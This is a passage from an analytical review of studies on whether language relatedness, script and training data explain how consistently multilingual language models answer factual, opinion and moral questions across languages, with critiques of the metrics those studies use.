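A gap of 30 to 47 points is very large, but it is unclear how much of it reflects relatedness. The first column compares each genus with itself, and the printed formula would make every score in it exactly 100 percent, because the source and target have the same correctly answered questions. The published scores are lower, so Mitrović and colleagues must have calculated them another way, presumably by comparing the individual languages within a genus. They do not specify whether they ever compared a language with itself. If they did, each of those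 comparisons adds a perfect score that has nothing to do with relatedness.

Albanian, Armenian and Javanese make this more serious because each is the only language from its genus in the data, so within its genus it can only be compared with itself. Mitrović and colleagues don't say whether the average leaves these genera out. They also removed every language in which a model got fewer than 20 answers right, which may have reduced other genera to a single language.

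Counting comparisons of a language with itself could substantially raise the same-genus figure for Llama-2-70B. Suppose relatedness had no effect, so that two different languages matched on 54 percent of questions whether or not they shared a genus. With self-comparisons counted, a genus with one language would score 100 percent, a genus with two would score 77, and a genus with five would score 63. If four genera in ten had one language and the other six had two, the average would be 86 percent, the published figure. Genera such as Slavic and Romance have more languages than that, and the researchers may well have excluded self-comparisons. But the size of the genus effect remains uncertain as long as it is unclear how the published figure was calculated.

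Differences in accuracy between genera could widen the gap further if the averages pool all correct answers. The results fit this possibility, since Germanic and Romance languages scored high as targets no matter which genus the model switched from. Kuki-Chin, a genus from the borderlands of India and Myanmar, scored low even when the source language had plentiful data.

Language family and script were also unreliable predictors. Indic and Slavic languages behaved very differently although both are Indo-European, and a common script did not guarantee a high score. Mitrović and colleagues conclude in their May 2026 conference paper that genus has an effect but that imbalances in training data remain the main factor.

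### Shared tokens and shared scripts

Qi and colleagues found high agreement between some unrelated languages, which suggests that relatedness is not the main cause of agreement. In mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large, English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Catalan were highly consistent with one another, as their common ancestry would suggest. But Vietnamese and Turkish were also remarkably consistent with these languages, although neither is related to them. All seven use the Latin alphabet. BLOOM-3b had a similar group but without Dutch, which was missing from its training text.

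A common alphabet lets languages share tokens, especially in names. Qi and colleagues measured this overlap by splitting parallel texts into tokens with each model's own tokenizer, then dividing the number of distinct tokens that occur in both languages by the number that occur in either. Overlap correlated more strongly with consistency when they measured it on the test questions than on Flores-200. This makes sense because the test questions contain the names that the model has to recognise. They repeated the analysis for BLOOM-3b with only the languages that its developers had officially included. Over the larger set of languages, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for the test questions and from 0.61 to 0.75 for Flores-200. Languages that the model had barely seen therefore don't explain the link between shared tokens and consistency.

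BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair is Russian and Ukrainian, but much of this agreement may come from the model handling two similar strings of letters in the same uninformed way. The pair's genetic similarity of 0.8 and vocabulary overlap of 0.76 fit the family account, but BLOOM's developers included neither language in its training text. A tokenizer built without Cyrillic text tends to cut Russian words into very short pieces, often single letters, so two languages with nearly the same alphabet will share most of their tokens. The model answered only about 22 percent of questions correctly in each language, compared with roughly 10 percent for random guessing. Several other pairs with high scores in BLOOM-3b, such as Ukrainian with Serbian, Belarusian or Bulgarian, may agree for the same reason.

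Qi and colleagues use Russian and Ukrainian to argue that relatedness is not enough to make a model's answers agree. When they asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b ranked London first in Russian but Moscow first in Ukrainian. The vocabulary overlap for this question was only 0.17, and the researchers suggest that the correct answer did not carry over because the two versions shared too few tokens. This is a vivid example but weak evidence, because a model with 22 percent accuracy produces many disagreements by chance. A better test would compare many high-overlap and low-overlap questions within the same pair of languages.

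Qi and colleagues conclude more broadly that facts may pass between languages shallowly, through shared tokens, and much less through any common representation of meaning. Their results support this for these models but do not prove it, because they compared one correlation with another and did not check whether related languages still agree more among pairs with equal token overlap. Related languages share tokens partly because they inherited the same words, so a strong effect of shared tokens may include some of the effect of descent.

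### Languages that the model has barely learned

Long answers can differ between languages in more ways than exam answers or single names can. Gupta and colleagues wrote 150 questions that call for long factual answers, gave them to twelve models in 30 languages, and scored how well each answer matched the English one from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.61 for Romance languages, 0.58 for Slavic, 0.39 for Indo-Aryan (the branch of Hindi and Bengali) and 0.29 for Dravidian. This order looks like an effect of language family, because the first three groups are Indo-European, like English, and Dravidian is not.

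The fifth group in their results makes that explanation unlikely. It contains the languages that fit none of the other four groups. By elimination, these include Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese, none of which are related to English. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.53 for this group, well above its score for Indo-Aryan, and all twelve models gave answers closer to English in this group than in the Indo-Aryan languages. German and Dutch are also in the group and must raise its average a little, but they are only two of about a dozen languages. Translation does not seem to explain the result either, because Hindi lost less than Japanese in the researchers' round-trip translation test.

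Training data explain these scores much better. Gupta and colleagues compared the languages each developer lists in its training data with those it does not. Aya-Expanse-8B averaged 0.56 for listed languages and 0.09 for the rest. Aya's developers built it for 23 languages, including Hindi but no Dravidian language, and its score of 0.06 for Dravidian reflects that choice. The difference between listed and unlisted languages was 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.04 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model from Google.

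Gupta and colleagues compared each language only with English, not with neighbouring languages. Punjabi answers could be far from the English ones but close to the Hindi ones, and these scores would not show it.

Sailor-7B allows a rough before-and-after comparison of the role of data, because its developers built it by training Qwen1.5-7B further on South-East Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. In the translator check by Wang and colleagues, agreement correlated with distance at −0.48 to −0.55 in Qwen1.5-7B and at −0.29 to −0.41 in Sailor-7B, and the link was weaker in Sailor-7B with each of the three translators. The languages' ancestry was the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the strength of the family pattern depends on the training data. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, however, because the extra training may have changed other things,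 such as accuracy or a preference for certain option letters.

### Rejecting false statements

Most of these tests ask a model to produce or choose the right answer. Park and colleagues instead asked models to judge statements as true or false, and found that differences between languages can appear only when the statements are false. For SWORD, published in September 2026, they took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each. Two versions replaced the subject or object with a random one, and two used a more plausible substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the facts and their false versions into 20,000 sentences in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese.

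Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88 percent of the true statements in Korean and 85 percent in German. When the false statements had random subjects, it correctly rejected 46 percent of them in German but only 25 percent in Korean and 24 percent in Japanese. Its high accuracy on the true statements came mostly from a tendency to answer "true".

Park and colleagues then calculated how much the correct judgements overlapped for each pair of languages. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the languages formed no clear groups on true statements but separated into a Western block and an Asian block on false ones. The researchers describe this separation as clustering by language family.

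Korean and Japanese make up the Asian block, but they are not a language family. The sample does include two genealogical groups, Germanic and Romance, but Park and colleagues report no split between them. The accuracy scores do not separate the two groups either. Llama 3.1 rejected fewer falsehoods in German than in any of the four Romance languages, for every type of false statement, while English scored near the top.

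Accuracy alone could produce the Western block. If errors were independent, Llama 3.1's overlap on statements with random subjects would be 33 percent for German and French and 19 percent for German and Korean. But it would be 14 percent for Korean and Japanese, so an Asian block needs further explanation. The model may reject the same few obviously false statements in both languages and accept nearly everything else. Similar grammar and the many words both languages borrowed from Chinese could also contribute.

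A simpler reason for the division is that Llama 3.1 officially supports all six European languages in the test but neither Korean nor Japanese. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it is the main reason, because Mistral Nemo had the same weakness even though its makers claim support for both languages. They also doubt that script is responsible, since Korean and Japanese look quite different in writing but the models did equally badly in both. In a preliminary test with Arabic, Llama 3.1 again accepted many falsehoods while Mistral Nemo did not. These results point to each model's training and are hard to explain by the properties of the languages.

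Gemini 2.5 Flash showed only weak clusters for both true and false statements. It rejected 78 percent of the statements with random subjects in both Korean and Japanese, within the 76 to 84 percent range for the European languages. Since Gemini also wrote the sentences, Park and colleagues advise against comparing its overall accuracy with that of other models and recommend looking at its pattern across languages instead. But using sentences Gemini wrote could affect that pattern too. If Gemini worded a Japanese sentence oddly, it might still interpret the sentence as intended when another model would not, which would make its results look more even across languages.

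The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rejected more random falsehoods in Korean than in English, but it accepted only 22 percent of the true statements in Korean. It tended to answer "false" in Korean, so its good scores on false statements do not mean that it could distinguish them from true statements.

### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

Qi and colleagues concluded that model size makes little difference. Within the BLOOM series, average RankC rose from 23 percent at 560 million parameters to 25 percent at 3 billion and 26 percent at 7.1 billion. The increase looks more substantial when compared with the random level of about 16 percent, since the score rose from 7 points above that level to 10. But accuracy also rose, from 21 to 28 percent, and higher accuracy by itself raises RankC.

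Mishra and colleagues used κₚ, which corrects for accuracy, and found a clearer trend. They tested eight Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 13,844 exam questions in each of 20 languages. The average κₚ across languages rose with model size (correlation 0.79). It was higher for science and mathematics than for the humanities and social sciences. A model also agreed more with itself across languages than with other models in the same language.

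The trend rests on only eight models from two developers, and κₚ also rises when a model becomes more confident in its answers. A more basic problem is that Mishra and colleagues did not compare related language pairs with unrelated ones, so the trend doesn't show whether the family effect changed. Average agreement across all pairs can rise while the gap between related and unrelated pairs stays the same. For example, if related pairs went from 0.3 to 0.5 and unrelated pairs from 0.1 to 0.3, average agreement would rise by 0.2, but the gap would still be 0.2.

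A correlation with distance cannot settle the question either. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as in the small models, but a correlation measures how regularly agreement falls with distance, not how much it falls. Agreement that ranges from 50 to 80 percent can have the same correlation with distance as agreement that ranges from 92 to 95 percent, though the difference would matter considerably to users.

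The figures from Gupta and colleagues are more useful here because they let us compare language groups at two model sizes. The table shows how consistent answers in Romance and Dravidian languages are with answers in English, with the smaller or lighter model first.

| Models | Romance | Dravidian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, 8B and 32B | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
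| Qwen2.5, 14B and 72B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.49 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.10 → 0.29 | 0.38 → 0.32 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.22 → 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Flash | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

The gap is smaller in the larger model in all six rows, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. It varies far more between developers. The larger Aya model has a gap of 0.53, while the smaller Gemma model, with less than a third of the parameters, has a gap of 0.22. Which languages a developer trains for seems to matter more than model size. In the Gemini models, the gap is about as large as the error that translation alone could introduce between Spanish and Tamil, so the true gap may be close to zero.

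All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the models that people use in late 2026 are much stronger. GPT-5.4's answers on the political votes, which matched across German, French, Italian and Romansh 97.9 percent of the time, hint at how the newer models behave. Those were not factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to any test. If all four languages match 97.9 percent of the time, each pair matches at least that often, so no pair can be more than 2.1 points ahead of another. German, the only one of the four that is not a Romance language, can therefore agree with the others only slightly less often than they agree among themselves.

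A model's answers may agree closely across languages on one test but differ more on a harder one. Park and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 scored 5 points lower in Korean than in German on a standard exam, but 26 to 28 points lower on plausible false statements.

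## Language slips, opinions and moral choices

A model's answers to a factual question can agree between two languages because both are correct. Correctness can't explain agreement on opinions and moral choices, which have no single right answer, or similarities in how the model slips into the wrong language. Researchers have measured how these behaviours vary between languages, but few have tested whether they vary less between related languages.

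### Replies in the wrong language

Models sometimes reply in a language other than the user's. If relatedness shaped these slips, a question in Slovak might get a reply in Czech. Mitrović and colleagues looked for this pattern in the same answers that they used for SwitchScore. Their measure is genus fidelity:

genus fidelity = replies in the same genus as the question ÷ all replies

Llama-2-7B scored 17 percent and Llama-2-70B 28 percent. Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-7B scored between 70 and 75 percent, and Apertus-8B scored 92 percent.

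The formula counts replies in the language of the question as well as replies in related languages, so a high score does not mean that a model's slips are into related languages. A model that answered every Slovak question in Slovak would score 100 percent without slipping. Albanian is alone in its genus, so its score is the share of replies in Albanian.

The measure also favours Germanic languages, because the Llama models usually fell back on English. English is Germanic, so an English reply to a German question counts as faithful, while an English reply to a Polish question does not. If 11 of the 137 languages in the test are Germanic, a model that answered everything in English would score 100 percent for those languages, zero for all others and 8 percent overall, almost half of Llama-2-7B's score.

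A second study, *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), checked whether every line of a reply was in the right language. Llama-2-70B passed on only 59 percent of German prompts, although its genus fidelity for Germanic languages was close to 100 percent. The two studies used different prompts, but English replies to German questions would explain the gap, since English is also Germanic and these slips don't lower genus fidelity.

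When models did reply in a language outside the question's genus, they mostly used one with plentiful training data. Mixtral nearly always switched to English, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often switched to Chinese, even from unrelated languages. Llama frequently answered Kazakh questions in English, although Kazakh has a better-resourced relative in Turkish. A cleaner test of relatedness would use only wrong-language replies, checking whether Czech, for example, appears more often after Slovak questions than after Korean ones.

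Chen and colleagues did compare slips with several kinds of language similarity. They used 14 languages and eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. For each language, they converted its confusion scores into shares that add up to 1 (*P*), did the same with its similarity scores (*Q*), and calculated how far apart the two sets of shares were:

divergence = Σ P · log(P/Q)

Lower values mean a closer match. Similarity in how languages divide meanings among words matched best, at 0.15. Spanish and Italian, for instance, each have one word for both "finger" and "toe". The structural features in WALS scored 0.19 and those in Grambank 0.27, while the family tree scored 12.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that descent is a poor guide to language confusion.

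The family tree's score is so bad partly because of how the calculation handles zeros. Languages from different families have a genetic similarity of exactly zero, and the formula cannot divide by zero, so the researchers add 0.0000000001 to every share. A single unrelated language that accounts for a tenth of the confusion then adds about 2.1 to the divergence, 14 times the whole score for word meanings. The score of 12.8 therefore mostly reflects that models sometimes confuse unrelated languages, and does not show whether they confuse related ones more often. Low scores can also mislead, because if confusion were spread evenly over all languages, a measure that rated every pair as equally similar would match it perfectly.

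Some apparent slips between related languages may also be errors by the language-detection software. When prompts and replies were both meant to be in the same language, Indonesian had the highest line-level confusion score in seven of the eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. Indonesian and Malay are so alike that detectors often mistake one for the other. Mitrović and colleagues count by genus, so this mistake doesn't affect their counts.

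There is little sign that language ancestry determines slips in newer models. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Phi 4 with worked examples in one language and questions in another. Patterns of confusion differed much more between models than patterns of accuracy did, and were most alike within a single developer's series. If ancestry determined the slips, the patterns should have been similar across models, because the languages' ancestry was the same for all of them. Languages that caused more confusion when used for the examples also tended to show more confusion when used for the questions, with a correlation of 0.63. This suggests that the properties of individual languages matter at least as much as the relationship between two languages.

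A model that slips into the wrong language may still be able to continue in the right one. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that when Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching, the wrong-language token was the most probable one in 57 percent of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99 percent of the time. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), where researchers used English text to make models forget facts, Qwen2 confused English with Chinese and Llama 3.1 confused it with Spanish. Chinese is unrelated to English, so models can mix up languages from different families.

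### Opinions and advice

For opinions, the most careful test of wording is *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026). A "polyglot" model would hold the same opinions in every language, while a "multitude" would answer like a collection of monolingual models with different values. The researchers used questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey translated by people, and so avoided the machine translation found in most such tests. They tested models in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

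Small changes in a prompt can change a model's opinion even within one language. Labat and colleagues therefore asked each question with the five answer options in all 120 possible orders, with letters or numbers as labels, and with three different endings to the prompt. Across eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of each question. They tested more than thirty open models on ten questions, then gave the seven most consistent models more questions, for a total of 24. Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave its most common answer only 59 percent of the time, or 77 percent after the researchers merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree.

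They then calculated what share of the uncertainty about a model's answer disappears once the language is known. The share is 100% if the model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, and zero if its answers vary in the same way in every language. Across the seven models, it ranged from about a sixth to a third. The choice of letters or numbers made almost no difference.

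The effect of language depended heavily on the question. Answers differed most between languages on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether adult children have a duty to care for ailing parents, whether work should come before spare time, and whether having children is a duty to society. In two languages, Llama-3.1-70B mostly agreed that work should come before spare time, while in three it was neutral and in three it disagreed. But all seven models, in all eight languages, mostly rejected the idea that employers should favour men over women. They approved of same-sex parents and of taxes to prevent pollution almost as consistently.

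Labat and colleagues suggest that developers' training against harmful answers may have produced this uniformity. If so, the close agreement between French and Spanish on gender equality is not evidence that common descent has an effect, because French and Russian agree just as closely. Relatedness could have more effect on answers about work and family duty, but the researchers did not test for this. Their measure shows that a model's answers depend on the language, but not which languages give similar answers. A model that agreed in the three Romance languages and disagreed in the rest would get the same score as one that agreed in Czech, English and Portuguese and disagreed in the rest. All eight languages are Indo-European, so the data could only show an effect of genus, by comparing the seven pairs that share a genus with the 21 that do not.

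The Swiss vote study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, allows a small comparison of this kind. It asked models to vote yes or no on 48 national proposals, based on short official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The table shows the share of proposals that got the same answer in every language, excluding refusals, and the share of yes votes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
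|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's yes-rate ranged from 19 to 82 percent among the three Romance languages. The 82 percent figure, for Romansh, is uncertain because the model refused to answer 42 percent of the time, leaving about 28 answers. If every refusal counted as a no, the Romansh rate would be about 48 percent, still well above the rate for French.

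These rates show that Mistral's French answers matched its German ones more often than its Romansh ones. Mistral voted yes on 8 of the 48 proposals in German and 9 in French. Even if no proposal got a yes in both languages, the answers would match on 31 proposals, or 65 percent. In Romansh it gave about 23 yes votes and 5 no votes, so at most 14 of the 28 answers, or 50 percent, could match the French ones. This comparison covers only one model and one pair of related languages. The study included a single language from outside the Romance genus and was not designed to test for language family. The proposal titles also stayed in German throughout, which may have made the answers more alike than fully translated prompts would have.

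Open-ended advice is harder to compare. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Romanian, three times each. The German replies shared the fewest strings of letters with the English ones and the French replies shared the most, although German is the only close relative of English in the sample. The measure reflects shared spellings, including those of the many words English borrowed from French, so it is weak evidence of whether the advice was the same.

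Replies to one prompt, "They said it would be better if we didn't come ...", did seem to divide by genus. English and German replies called the question ambiguous, and the German ones asked for clarification in all three runs. French replies offered reflective guidance, while Spanish, Italian and Romanian replies went straight to practical advice. But Baluta later describes the Spanish replies as also asking for more context, which undermines the division. She was the only assessor, and she did not test for an effect of language family.

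### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

Tests of relatedness need more languages than these studies include. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 107. The researchers asked 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The 460 scenarios vary six factors: species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of lives at stake. Each language gets a row of six numbers, such as how often the model saves people over pets. The researchers then used an algorithm to group languages with similar rows into four clusters.

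Jin and colleagues did not test whether the clusters follow language families, but the lists they published for several models allow a rough check. For each of the six genera with at least six languages in the test, the table gives the share of pairs within the genus that fall in the same cluster. The last row gives the share for all pairs, related or not.

| Genus | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
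| Slavic | 70% | 52% |
| Germanic | 25% | 31% |
| Indic | 22% | 29% |
| Romance | 46% | 32% |
| Turkic | 40% | 47% |
| Bantu | 27% | 67% |
| All six genera together | 42% | 42% |
| Any two languages | 26% | 36% |

Related languages share a cluster more often than languages in general, by 16 percentage points for Llama and 6 for GPT-4. Most of this difference comes from the Slavic languages. Without them, related pairs share a cluster 30 percent of the time for Llama and 37 percent for GPT-4, barely above the rates for any two languages. Llama's four clusters each contain a different one of the Germanic languages German, English, Dutch and Yiddish.

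In both models, some of the most closely related languages are in different clusters, with Serbian separated from Croatian and Bosnian, and Zulu from Xhosa. Script might explain why Serbian is separate, since Google Translate, which produced the prompts, writes Serbian in Cyrillic and the other two in Latin letters. Script cannot explain why Zulu and Xhosa are separate, because both use Latin letters. Hindi and Urdu share a cluster in Llama but not in GPT-4.

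Sorting languages into four clusters is imprecise, because two languages with nearly identical preferences can land in different clusters. The answers are also noisy. When the researchers reworded the English prompts and repeated the test in 14 languages, Llama 3 gave matching answers to two wordings 81 percent of the time, so 81 percent is a better benchmark than 100 for agreement between two languages. The clusters offer little support for a family effect outside the Slavic languages, though the effect may be larger than they suggest.

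### Weak command, culture or relatedness

A model's answers can differ between languages because it knows one language poorly, the training text in each language reflects its speakers' views, or the languages are unrelated. Each cause would produce a different pattern of disagreement.

A model that is weak in a language should tend to guess or give a stock answer. Llama 3.1 70B shows signs of this in the moral dilemmas. In one cluster of languages, which includes Lao, Khmer, Odia and Uyghur, it saved the fitter person about half the time, as it would by guessing. In another, which includes Hausa, Igbo and Hmong, it chose pets over people more often, which also brings the rate closer to 50 percent. Most languages in these two clusters have little text online, though Dutch has plenty. Two related languages could fall in the same cluster simply because the model is weak in both.

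Jin and colleagues found no link between a language's number of speakers and how much the model's choices differed from people's, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.09. This is weak evidence against an effect of training data, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Hausa has more than a hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic but less text online.

A model's weak command of some languages cannot explain all the differences in its answers between languages. Llama 4 voted yes on 94 percent of the Swiss proposals in Italian, which has plenty of training text, but on 58 percent in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers.

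If culture were responsible, a model's answers in each language should resemble the views of the people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with people's and found that English prompts generally gave the closest match, even when the human judgements came from Chinese speakers. This suggests that the models' better command of English outweighed any cultural knowledge that Chinese prompts brought out. The comparison with Swiss votes also showed no sign of a cultural effect. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the gaps between a model's French and German answers did not follow the gaps between the cantons. The author estimates that this test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, so it could easily have missed a cultural effect of that size.

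Cultural differences can also make a model's answers differ between closely related languages. The Swiss study cites 2026 work by Oleg Smirnov, in which switching between Russian and Ukrainian could reverse the ideological framing of a model's answer. The two languages are about as close as Spanish and Portuguese, but people write about the war between Russia and Ukraine very differently in each. In other cases, the effect of culture could be mistaken for the effect of relatedness. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish share an ancestor, but the countries where they are spoken also have much of their politics in common. Comparing Swedish with Finnish would help to separate the two effects, because Sweden and Finland have similar institutions but unrelated languages.

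*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) also helps narrow down the cause, by varying the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. It tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. A model might read a dilemma in Chinese but explain its judgement in English, or the reverse. The language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much variation as the language of the dilemma. Misunderstanding the question is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the differences, at least in two languages that models know well. English and Chinese are unrelated, so the experiment cannot test for an effect of language family. Repeating it with Spanish and Portuguese, and then with Spanish and Basque, would begin to test for one.

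## Statistical studies that weigh relatedness against data, script and geography

Spanish and Portuguese share an ancestor, but they also share an alphabet, a region and much of their subject matter, and both have plentiful training text. Any of these could explain why a model gives matching answers in the two languages. Comparing this pair with Spanish and Basque would help, because Basque has the same alphabet and region but a different ancestry. But Basque also has far less text online, so the comparison would not fully separate the effect of ancestry from that of training data.

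A confounder here is a factor that is correlated with relatedness and also affects agreement. Suppose a model's answers match on 70 percent of questions when two languages share a script and on 50 percent when they don't, and relatedness has no effect. If 80 percent of related pairs share a script but only 30 percent of unrelated pairs do, related pairs will average 66 percent agreement and unrelated pairs 56 percent. Relatedness then appears to add 10 points, all of which come from script.

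Confounders can hide a real effect as well as exaggerate one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), which tested whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another in African languages, includes an example of each. One statistic of the model's activations had a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome when all the languages were pooled, but only 0.06 after controlling for language. For another statistic, the correlation went from −0.01 to −0.13 after the same adjustment.

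### Script, family and region

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) compared script, family and region on the same data. The researchers took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, such as Arabic or Tamil. They used RankC to compare each model's top five continuations with those for the all-English sentence. Like Qi and colleagues, they tested encoders (XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R), encoder-decoders (mT5 and mT0) and decoders (two Llama 3 models).

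One study divided its languages into two groups in three ways: by whether they use Latin script, whether they are Indo-European, and whether they are European. Languages in the same group as English generally had higher consistency. Script made the largest difference in the encoder and decoder models, while all three factors mattered less in the encoder-decoder models.

However, the design favors script as an explanation. Only a name changes, so grammar has little chance to matter. Names also often keep their spelling in languages that use Latin letters. Paris, for example, is also "Paris" in German and Indonesian. If the researchers kept such cases, the mixed sentence was identical to the English one, so the answers had to match.

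Ai and colleagues also examined each factor separately. Most of the Indo-European languages in their set are European, and most of the European ones are Indo-European, so the splits by family and geography largely coincide. It would be more informative to compare Vietnamese and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet but are unrelated to English, with Hindi and Armenian, which are related to English but use other scripts. The researchers also found that transliterating names, or respelling them in another script, did not raise consistency. This suggests that script alone is not the explanation, although the model may simply be unfamiliar with the respelled names.

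Languages written in two scripts allow a cleaner test of the effect of script, because ancestry and grammar stay the same. Blaschke and colleagues included eight such languages in a study of topic classification, in which a program assigns each sentence to one of seven topics. They trained classifiers in one language and tested them in another. One kind of classifier used representations from mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google. When the language and script both stayed the same, its accuracy in these languages was 42 to 80 percent. When only the script changed, accuracy was 8 to 46 percent, excluding Chinese, whose traditional and simplified characters overlap. Shared ancestry was therefore of limited use to mBERT without a shared script. Some of these languages, such as Kashmiri, are rare online, so mBERT may have handled them poorly in at least one script.

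In the same study, Blaschke and colleagues converted the sentences into Latin letters and compared pairs of languages that had originally shared a script with pairs that had not. The two groups' scores still differed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap, fell only from 0.51 to 0.37. Languages with a common script evidently have other things in common that help transfer.

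### Which similarity predicts transfer for which task

Blaschke and colleagues mainly asked which kind of similarity predicts cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training in another. Transfer and matching answers both depend on what a model can share between languages, though good transfer does not guarantee matching answers. The study covers 263 languages from 33 families. Its tasks include topic classification, part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) and dependency parsing (working out which word depends on which).

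For each test language, the researchers correlated the scores of models trained on different languages with each training language's similarity to the test language. Because each correlation covers only one test language, an unusually easy test set cannot create a correlation. The table shows the correlations averaged over test languages.

| Task | Strongest predictor | Other good predictors |
|---|---|---|
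| Parsing | Grammar in lang2vec (0.57) | Grammar in Grambank (0.42) |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Grammar in lang2vec (0.37) | Shared words (0.33) |
| Topics, from character sequences | Shared three-character sequences (0.65) | Shared characters, similar basic vocabulary (0.49 each) |
| Topics, from the same text in Latin letters | Similar basic vocabulary (0.61) | Family tree, shared three-character sequences (0.55 each) |
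| Topics, from mBERT | Shared characters (0.27) | None |

Similar grammar helps with grammatical tasks, and similar spelling helps a program that works from spelling alone. Relatedness on the family tree was not the strongest predictor for any task. With mBERT's representations, accuracy depended on which languages were in mBERT's training text, and every kind of similarity predicted little. Average accuracy was 68 percent when that text included both languages, 47 percent with only the test language, 36 percent with only the training language, and 33 percent with neither.

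Blaschke and colleagues then put all the predictors into one statistical model for each task. Relatedness had an independent effect in every model. With the other predictors held fixed, going from no relationship to the closest possible one was associated with a rise of 36 points in parsing accuracy and 28 in tagging accuracy. A shared script was associated with a rise of 6 points in parsing and 13 in tagging.

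The 36-point estimate for relatedness needs careful reading because relatedness is closely correlated with similarity in basic vocabulary. One estimate can rise and the other fall with little change in how well the model fits. In the same analysis, similar basic vocabulary appeared to lower parsing accuracy by 13 points, and it is hard to see why familiar words would harm a parser. The sum of the two estimates, 23 points, is more trustworthy than either one alone. The analysis also leaves out pairs with missing information, which reduced the grammatical tasks to 19 training languages and 31 test languages.

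### Adjusting for training data

In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language family from that of the amount of training data. They had GPT-4 translate 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, and had Llama 2 do the same with 26 languages. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts words and phrases that match the original sentence, and BERT similarity, which uses another model's representations to compare the meanings.

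They first predicted each score from the amount of training text alone, then tested whether the part of the score this didn't explain differed between language families. The table shows how far some groups scored above or below the Romance languages after this adjustment. A dash means the group was not in the Llama 2 comparison.

| Group | Llama 2, BLEU | GPT-4, BLEU | GPT-4, BERT similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
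| Germanic | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Slavic | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Afro-Asiatic | – | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Turkic | – | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| Atlantic-Congo | – | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Niger-Congo | – | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Sino-Tibetan | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that language family has an independent influence. But they controlled only for training data in this analysis, so the low scores for Sino-Tibetan could equally reflect script, grammar or a lack of shared words. The adjustment for data is also rough for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not disclosed that model's training text and the researchers used word counts from its predecessor, GPT-3, instead. Any difference in data that those counts miss would look like an effect of family.

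In the last column, Romance unexpectedly falls below most of the other groups, even though its unadjusted score of 0.96 was the highest. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 paraphrases more freely in languages close to English. I think the simpler and more likely explanation is that the score cannot go above 1. Scores rise steeply among languages with little text, so a straight line through them predicts scores above 1 for the Romance languages.

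The table also lists Atlantic-Congo and Niger-Congo separately, although Atlantic-Congo is the largest branch of Niger-Congo. After the adjustment, the BLEU scores of these two groups differ by 0.12, which is more than the difference between Romance and Turkic, two unrelated groups.

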